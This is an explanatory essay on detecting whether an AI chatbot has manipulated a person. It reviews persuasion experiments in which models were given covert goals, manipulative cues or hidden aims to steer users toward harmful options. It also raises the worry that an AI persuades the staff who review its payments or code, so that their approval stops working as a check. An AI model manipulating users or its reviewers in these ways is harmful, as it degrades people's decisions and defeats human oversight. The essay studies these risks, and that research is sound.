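# Detecting when a person has been manipulated by an AI system

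## What has to be shown before we can say a person was manipulated

People ask chatbots for advice about money, health, politics and their private lives, and the advice changes what some of them believe and do. Much of this influence is ordinary, as when someone reads an argument, finds it good and acts on it. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example through deceit, hidden aims or exploited weaknesses. Detecting it means starting from what the person now thinks or has done, and from any surviving record of the conversation, and working back to what the AI system contributed.

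Suppose a 60-year-old man keeps his savings in a fund of large, established companies. After discussing his retirement with a chatbot for a week, he moves most of the money into a fund that invests in young robotics and space firms. Within a year, the new fund loses a quarter of its value. His daughter reads the chat log and concludes that the chatbot manipulated him. To support that conclusion, she has to answer four questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

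We have to show that his belief or choice changed. The money moving isn't enough to show this, because he may have wanted more risk for years and opened the chat only to find out how to take it. Unless somebody recorded his view beforehand, the daughter is comparing his present opinion with her memory of an old one.

We have to show that the AI caused the change. Share prices rose that week, and a former colleague had been boasting about his gains. Either might have led to the same change without the chatbot.

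We have to show that the influence worked by manipulation. If the replies set out both funds' fees, past returns and worst years, and he weighed them, then the chatbot persuaded him, perhaps into a mistake. It would point to manipulation if the replies gave a made-up deadline, played on his shame at having saved too little, and left out that the chatbot's owner earns a commission on the risky fund.

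The man's loss is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because a sensible investment can also lose money. Even if the fund had doubled, the chatbot could still have manipulated him into investing.

### What the words mean

Influence is the broadest term. It covers any change in a person's beliefs, choices or actions that the AI caused, fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as an imminent threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion leaves the person able to resist, at least in theory, and is either rational persuasion or manipulation.

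Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes it in everyday terms as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. Deception, which means instilling a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. In the savings example, the invented deadline is deceptive, but playing on the man's shame need not be, since every sentence could be true.

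Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's survey of the debate, *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts the main accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it does, and define it as influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Critics point to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulation and which are hard to miss. Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. If the critics are right, a person who knew that a chatbot was pushing him could still have been manipulated.

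Even with an agreed definition, manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. A week of chat about retirement could easily contain both kinds of persuasion, so telling them apart requires its own tests.

Whether the person was harmed is a separate question. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever the outcome, from outcome harm, the damage that results from the new belief or act. Fair persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome, since good arguments may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something nobody knew the child was allergic to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of manipulation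 with a good outcome, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. Some laws nonetheless tie manipulation to harm. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A daughter relying on that article would need an answer to the fourth question, though a philosopher asking whether the chatbot wronged her father might not need one.

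### Attempts and effects

An attempt is manipulative behaviour by the AI, and an effect is a change that the AI causes in the person. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might repeatedly use false urgency with a man who ignores it and later moves his money because of what a colleague told him. Or he might change his mind because of the chatbot, even though its replies contained nothing manipulative.

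The best evidence that the two do not always occur together comes from nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health, learned more about it, and gave their opinion again. Roughly a third read cards with arguments favouring one side. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which had a covert goal of winning them over and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest talked to the same model, but the researchers told it to pursue its covert goal with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency.

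A second language model then searched the public-policy conversations for those cues. It found them in 30.3% of replies where the model had orders to use them and in 8.8% where it had none. Yet on those same policy questions the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed or hardened their view, although both changed more often than the card readers. Appeals to fear and guilt even went along with less change, while maligning an out-group went along with more. (These last figures are exploratory correlations, with no correction for the number of comparisons.)

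More than tripling the rate of manipulative cues therefore produced no detectable extra effect. Such cues may add little to ordinary argument in a short chat, or these ones may have been clumsy, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that a count of cues isn't enough to infer an effect. It doesn't show how beliefs were changed, so the researchers called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because a changed belief may result as much from fair argument as from manipulation.

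Some evaluations deliberately measure only whether a model attempts to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade on topics including conspiracy theories and incitement, and found that many frequently would. This helps developers decide what to fix, but it doesn't show whether any reader would have been persuaded.

### From a group to one person

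The finance task in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues closely resembles the case of the savings. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then saw arguments for one of the funds, either in conversation with an AI model or on cards. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 327 of 502 (65%) switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 314 of 504 (62%) switched after talking to the model without that instruction, and 153 of 435 (35%) switched after only reading cards. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the gap of about 30 percentage points is good evidence that conversation with the AI swayed people more than the cards did.

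We can't tell from these figures whether any particular person among the 327 switched because of the chat. Out of every 100 similar people, about 65 switched after the chat and about 35 would have switched after reading the cards, so at least 30 of the 65 switched because of the chat. We also can't tell what that person would have done if left alone, because the cards argued for the same fund.

An average effect also doesn't show how much any one person's attitudes changed. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 British participants in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by an average of around 10 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. That average could result from everyone moving 10 points, or from one person in five moving 50 points while the rest didn't move.

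Courts have long faced this difficulty. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) observes that "scientists generalize while courts particularize". Research may establish that benzene causes cancer, but the court must decide whether benzene caused this plaintiff's leukaemia. The paper calls testimony about the general finding "framework evidence" and testimony that applies it to the case "diagnostic evidence", and argues that courts should admit the two under different standards. Epidemiologists similarly distinguish general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular individual (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*). The finance experiment would give the daughter framework evidence that a chatbot can change which fund people prefer,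 but she would still have to find diagnostic evidence.

### Scoring a test

Any method for identifying manipulated people, whether a questionnaire, a trained observer or a program that reads transcripts, will make mistakes. To count those mistakes, we need ground truth, which means knowing, independently of the test, whether each person was manipulated. Imagine that we somehow know this for 100 chatbot users, and that a test flags some of them as manipulated.

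| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not manipulated | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the people examined who were manipulated (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of manipulated people whom the test flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people who weren't manipulated whom the test leaves unflagged (81 of 90, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were manipulated (8 of 17, or 47%), so most of the flags are false alarms. The test classifies 89 of the 100 people correctly, one fewer than if it had flagged nobody.

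According to the primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a test's sensitivity and specificity stay broadly stable as a condition becomes rarer, but its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, falls. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% when half the people tested have the condition, and 19% when 5% do. Bayes' rule gives the general formula for calculating it.

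Nobody knows the base rate of manipulation by AI, but there are reasons to expect a low one in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. This category differs from manipulation, since it includes conversations in which the chatbot flatters a delusion the user already had. The rate per conversation also differs from the rate per person, since one person may have hundreds of conversations. Still, a test with 90% specificity, applied to conversations like these, would produce far more false alarms than true detections.

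### Who needs the answer

How much a false alarm or a miss matters depends on who will use the result. A developer testing a model before release does not need to decide whether any particular person was manipulated. If a false alarm means another round of testing, it does much less harm than a manipulative model that reaches millions of users. Researchers estimating an average can tolerate many errors about individuals, as long as the errors are not biased in one direction.

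For a clinician assessing one patient, a sensitive test may be enough as a first step even if it is not very specific, because asking a few more questions about a chatbot does little harm. Telling a patient that his convictions are not really his own is more serious and needs much better evidence.

Courts also judge individuals, and their errors can take a person's money or damage their reputation. In an American civil case over a harmful exposure, the plaintiff must show that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm. A flag from the test in the table would not meet that standard alone, even for showing that the person was manipulated, because the probability is only 47%.

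Manipulation matters to employers when they rely on staff to check an AI system's work, such as by approving its payments or code. The worry is that the system has persuaded the reviewer to approve its work, so the approval no longer works as a check. A false alarm may take only an hour of a second reviewer's time, while a missed case lets the payment through. A false alarm matters more if the employer means to discipline the first reviewer.

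### Why ground truth is scarce

In the table, we assumed we knew who the ten were, but in practice we almost never do. Saying that the chatbot changed the man's mind means that he would have thought otherwise without it, and nobody can observe what he would have thought if the conversation hadn't happened. An experiment can estimate this with a comparison group, but only on average. The experimenter knows who talked to the manipulative model, but not which of them would have changed their minds anyway.

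Researchers also cannot ethically produce the cases that matter most, such as a lost pension, to calibrate a test on them. Akbulut and colleagues held that inducing real harm in participants is indefensible, so they invented the funds, kept the stakes to a small bonus and explained the deception afterwards. The third question is hard for a different reason. Somebody must decide which replies count as manipulative, and on a small set of hard examples from the same project, experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance.

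Real conversations have real stakes, but a transcript seldom reveals the user's values or what the user did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly scored the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret or actions taken on a false belief. They found such signs of a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions at odds with the user's own values in 0.018%. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since people may act on bad guidance without realising it, or realise it and never tell the chatbot. The man with the savings would probably leave no such sign, because the data would show only that he asked about funds for seven days and then stopped.

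## Measuring whether beliefs changed

The daughter in the savings example has no record of what her father thought before he opened the chat. Asking him now is not a reliable substitute, because people often misremember their earlier opinions. Researchers avoid this problem by asking people for their opinions both before and after they talk to the AI. With a randomly assigned comparison group, they can tell whether beliefs changed across the group that used the AI and whether the AI caused the change.

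### The procedure

Researchers choose a statement, such as "The government should raise the tax on petrol", and each participant rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A participant may misread the statement or click carelessly, so many studies average several ratings. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used three for each political issue.

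A computer then randomly assigns people either to talk to the AI or to join a comparison group. The comparison group's task determines what the experiment measures. If its members chat with the same model about an unrelated topic such as gardening, the difference between the groups is the effect of the persuasive conversation. If they read an article arguing the same side, the difference is only what conversation adds to text. Everyone then rates the same statement again, and ideally once more some weeks later.

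Let A₁ and A₂ be the AI group's average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ the comparison group's. Then:

Effect of the AI = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose 500 people talk to the AI and their average rises from 40 to 52, while the average among 500 people in the comparison group rises from 42 to 45. The AI group shifted by 12 points and the comparison group by 3, so the estimated effect is 9 points.

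Many papers calculate the effect slightly differently. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so we could ignore the first ratings and subtract 45 from 52, which gives 7. That is too low in our example, because the AI group happened to start 2 points behind. Hackenburg and colleagues also compare final ratings, but use regression to adjust for the first ones. If people who start 1 point apart typically finish 0.8 points apart, the adjusted effect is 7 + 0.8 × 2, or 8.6 points.

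The first rating also makes the estimate more precise. People's opinions about a petrol tax differ far more than one conversation is likely to change them, and adjusting for each person's first rating removes much of that variation. If ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points, and the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the margin of error with 500 people per group falls from about 3.1 points to 1.9. Without first ratings, the study would need nearly three times as many people to be as precise.

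### Why before-and-after ratings mislead

Without the comparison group, we would have attributed all 12 points to the AI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans that shows how large this mistake can be. Each participant read a short neutral text about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave their position on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, one group watched an unrelated video, another wrote answers to fixed questions about their own reasoning, and a third discussed their reasoning with an AI instructed to stay neutral. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it in groups of three, and rated it a last time.

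| | Unrelated video | Written prompts | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their score after the activity | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Average size of change after the activity, in scale points | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average size of change by the end, after the group discussion | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

After talking to the AI, 30.1% of people changed their score, compared with 17.4% after watching a video that had nothing to do with the policy. The excess is 12.7 percentage points, or about 42% of the changes in the AI group. A study of the AI group alone would have reported only the 30.1%. With nearly 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the excess is about 6 points either way. The written prompts are the better comparison for measuring what the AI added to seven minutes of structured thinking. Compared with them, the excess falls to 7.1 points, or about 24% of the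 changes.

Some people may have changed their minds during an unrelated video because they were still thinking about the text they had read. Others were probably torn between two neighbouring scores and picked one the first time and the other the second.

By the end of the group discussion, people in all three groups had changed their ratings by about the same amount. The AI seems to have brought forward changes that the other groups made once they talked to people. A second rating taken straight after the AI conversation would show extra change, but one taken half an hour later would not.

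The views of a whole sample can also drift in one direction. Averaged over all three groups, participants finished about a third of a scale point more opposed to police facial recognition than they started. If the researchers had studied only the AI group, they might have concluded that a neutral chatbot turns people against the technology.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, asked 483 participants to rate their attitude to a contested topic before, between and after viewing a page of search results and hearing an AI-generated podcast about it. Most participants changed their attitude. Everyone received both, so the study can't show how many would have changed their attitude without either. It can compare the two orders, and attitudes changed more when the podcast came first.

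### Faults in the ratings and how to correct them

People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, because chance helped to make the first one extreme. This is called regression to the mean. If the average rating is 50 and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, people who first averaged 20 will average 50 − 0.8 × 30, or 26, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This drift is most misleading when the AI argues against each person's existing view, because the ratings then drift in the direction the AI is arguing. Researchers can correct for this by choosing and scoring a comparison group by the same rule, then subtracting its average change from that of the group that talked to the AI. Both groups drift by the same 6 points, so the subtraction removes the drift.

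A comparison group helps less against demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, because someone who has just heard ten arguments for a petrol tax can guess this and someone who chatted about gardening can't. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019) repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. This information did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not reliably change them.

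The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises inattention as a less comforting explanation. If inattention protects survey experiments, that protection may be weaker in a long conversation with a chatbot, where people have to read and answer the replies.

Researchers who still worry that participants are giving the answers they think are wanted can create this bias on purpose, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) propose in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In a study of beliefs, the researchers would tell some participants that they expect high ratings and others that they expect low ones. The unbiased average should lie between the two groups' averages, as long as the experiment's ordinary hints are weaker than these deliberate ones. A review of the evidence, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, concludes that good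 design is normally enough to deal with the bias, and that such bounds work well where doubt remains.

Another check is to compare effects between people who give flattering answers elsewhere and people who don't. In a field experiment on social media creators during the 2024 American elections, 73% of participants listed effects on political attitudes among the study's likely purposes. The researchers used official turnout records to identify participants who had falsely reported voting. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports nearly identical estimated effects for these participants and those who had reported accurately.

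*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides some direct evidence on demand effects in chatbot studies. Telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. If participants had mainly wanted to please the researchers, the disclosure should have made it more persuasive. The result doesn't rule out demand effects, because a warning may also make people resist, and the resistance could outweigh the wish to please.

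The first rating can distort the second. Someone who has just answered 70 may answer 70 again to seem consistent, which would hide a real shift. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs with and without repeated ratings in six studies and found that repeated ratings greatly increased precision with little or no bias. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw later varied the design of six classic experiments in three samples totaling 13,163 American adults, in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Classic survey experiments differ from conversations with an AI, so a cautious researcher would still give a random subset of people only the second rating and check that the effect is the same. A first questionnaire may also prompt people to think about the issue. To limit this,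 Li and colleagues asked only for participants' position at the start and left every other question until after the activity.

Ceiling effects arise because a person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, however persuasive the AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate. Having the AI argue against each person's current view also leaves room for movement, but it increases regression to the mean.

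A rating of agreement can miss a change in how firmly someone holds a view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' opinions, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence of strengthening. The same pattern could appear if people were nearly certain to begin with, because their confidence would have little room to rise, so interpreting such a result requires knowing the starting levels.

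### How large the shifts are and how long they last

The average of around 10 points that Simon reports comes from the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which are among the largest on AI persuasion. Some of the 42,000 or so participants took part more than once, giving 76,977 sets of ratings. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the model had instructions to persuade them of a particular position.

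Participants finished an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation, enough to move someone from 45, just below neutral, to 54. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, and about 26 among people who initially disagreed.

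These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The 9.4-point figure does not show whether the persuasion was fair. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. This resembles rational persuasion, but 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive, however. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

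A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the same fraction applied to the overall average shift, it would fall from 9.4 points to between 3 and 4. People may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones since. Some of the original shift may also have been politeness towards the researchers, which would affect answers less a month later.

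Some participants don't return to give later ratings. If the people the chatbot annoyed are the most likely to leave, it will look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants before the second rating, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis assuming that none of the missing participants had changed their views. When many people are missing, no such assumption is safe, so a study should at least report how many left each group.

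### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A nine-minute session is too short to measure the effect a chatbot might have by nudging its user a little at a time. To measure that effect, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in three American states, let them use the service for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

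For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction told it to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic was relevant. The other 1,738 people used the same service without the instruction. The researchers randomly chose 632 of those 1,738 to have one conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Of the 632, 514 took the survey. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about an unrelated topic.

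Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a five-point scale, those shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

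Velez and colleagues' design deals with several of the faults above. They scored the comparison group in the same direction as the treated group, so regression to the mean cancels out, and they adjusted for six earlier ratings instead of one. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so unequal dropout can't easily explain the result.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

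The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those who met such an argument, we can estimate its effect on them by dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51. The result is about 0.067 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were slight, with a median of 54 words on basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

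Timing also favours the open conversation, because people rated their views minutes after it, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among the quarter of respondents whose own messages had given the chatbot an opportunity to make its covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, though this is only suggestive because those people were not a random group. Covert influence faded in an earlier trial on the same service, where a hidden instruction to defend social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations while it was active, 0.10 three weeks later, and a statistically insignificant 0.03 after nine weeks. Demand effects may also widen the gap, since people were far more likely to notice that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them.

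The experiment was large enough to show that an average covert effect above about 0.07 standard deviations is unlikely. Its estimate of a 1-point shift in votes was less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close referendum. Weekly ratings showed no clear effect at any stage, but their margin of error was roughly as large as the final effect, so they could not have detected a slow build-up to it.

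Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended but dropped it because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted. The small average could also include a few large changes. If one person in a hundred had moved by two standard deviations and the rest not at all, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

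It is hard to say whether a real company would be better or worse at persuading its users. The researchers probably helped the chatbot by paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week and by choosing a subject on which opinions should move easily. But the consent form warned that participants might meet persuasive material, and the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained. A company could train a model to persuade, or have it argue harder and more often, though users would then be more likely to notice.

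The result also doesn't apply to people who raise the subject themselves. The man with the savings asked about funds for seven days, so his chatbot never had to bring them up itself.

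## Measuring what people do

Much of the harm that people fear from manipulation comes from an act, such as a payment, a vote or a signature, so researchers try to measure actions as well as opinions. The man with the savings, for example, lost money because he moved it into a risky fund. He would have lost nothing if he had merely formed a higher opinion of robotics firms.

Actions are also harder to fake. A participant may move a slider from 40 to 55 just to be agreeable, but fewer people will part with money to please a researcher. Actions often leave records too. The father's bank has a record of the day he moved his savings, but nobody wrote down what he thought of the fund before he opened the chat.

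The drawback is that researchers can rarely ask a person for the same signature twice, as they can with an opinion. Without a first measurement to subtract, they need a comparison group to show how many people would have signed anyway.

Researchers can ask people what they would do, record their real choices, signatures and payments, or check what they do weeks later. Each measure generally gives stronger evidence than the one before it, but it also costs more and is harder to justify ethically.

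### Intentions and choices

Asking about imaginary decisions is inexpensive, and it lets researchers steer people towards harmful options, which would be indefensible in real life. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant worked through three scenarios about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one designed to suit the person described and three designed to do harm, such as a cheap product with an expensive subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

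One version of the assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second had a hidden aim, and its prompt awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and none for the good one. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

| Share of decisions | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
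|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional troubles: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional troubles: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The table gives two figures where the paper's results section and abstract differ. By either set, the hidden aim increased harmful moves by roughly 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario. The list of techniques made no clear difference to how often people moved.

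The harmful moves include switches from one harmful option to another, so these figures overstate how many people the assistant talked out of a good choice. They also reflect opinions more than actions, because the researchers treated each person's highest-rated option as their decision, and nobody bought anything or had to live with the result. To protect participants, the researchers excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, and afterwards they explained which options were best and why. The exclusion means the results don't cover some of the people who may be easiest to manipulate.

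A choice is better evidence when the participant gets what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or an AI agent to pick an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored" in their own records, without telling participants. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search engine promoted those books through placement, and 61.2% of the time when the AI agent promoted them.

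Because a random fifth of the books were sponsored, people would have picked a sponsored one roughly 20% of the time if promotion had no influence. The rate with the search engine was close to that, so it barely affected their choices. Few measures of behaviour have such a benchmark. The worst outcome for a participant was a less enjoyable book, which makes the secrecy easier to defend.

### Signatures

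Signing a petition is free, but it attaches a person's name to a cause. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign.

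The AI increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who chatted to an AI about a neutral topic. It had less effect on some actions it had not been told to encourage. In the first experiment, participants gave the campaign an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8 pence. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money for the campaign, though that result depended heavily on one of the eight petitions.

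The researchers also asked participants for their opinion of the petition before and after the conversation. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

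One reason may be that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A supporter who signs because an AI urged her to has been influenced, but ratings of her opinion before and after might show no change.

The weak correlations are less conclusive than they look. Each of the eight strategies increased signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation in signing for changes in opinion to predict. The correlations also compare groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

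Using real petitions raises an ethical problem that imaginary ones don't. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and the signatures went to real campaigns. The researchers debriefed everyone afterwards, but debriefing doesn't by itself withdraw a signature.

### Money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with professional fundraisers. After a text conversation, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Of these, 1,528 had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, and 341 to an AI about an unrelated topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

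Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and those who donated also gave more on average.

The donations are good evidence that the conversations influenced people, but they are no evidence of manipulation, because a fundraiser could bring in donations with either guilt or sound reasons. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which could well be rational persuasion.

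The sums were small, but this kind of research isn't cheap. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, and the researchers also paid participants for their time, plus bonuses. A lottery can put a larger sum at stake, because everyone decides what to do with a prize but only a winner receives it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

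People rated ChatGPT's advice about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out an effect, since ChatGPT could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Still, it shows that people can rate one source of advice as much more convincing than another without a detectable difference in what they do.

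Maier and colleagues' study also differed from the fundraising experiment because neither adviser had instructions to push for a donation. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT and the human advisers both suggested about £36. The researchers told participants truthfully whether they would be talking to an AI or a person, and promised them that the study involved no deception. That is easier to defend ethically, but it rules out testing an AI with a secret aim.

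### Behaviour months later

To find out whether influence lasts, researchers have to contact participants again and give them another chance to act. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered its participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what people gave this time.

In the same project's experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after a median of ten months. Follow-ups like these are slow and lose participants. A new donation decision also differs slightly from the original one, since people may feel they have already given.

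How long the influence lasts matters less when the act can't be undone. The charity kept the first donation even though the influence had apparently worn off by the second. Likewise, if a chatbot convinces a man to sell his fund, he only has to stay convinced until the sale goes through.

### Opinions and actions in the same study

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as opinions. They compared people who read cards with people who talked to an AI that had a covert goal and, in some cases, instructions to manipulate.

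The researchers scored changes of opinion according to where each person started on a 100-point scale. If someone leaned against the side that the AI or cards argued for, crossing the midpoint counted as a "flip". For everyone else, a view counted as "strengthened" if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Each participant then faced two further decisions, one of which involved money:

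- In the policy studies, they could sign an anonymous petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic group.
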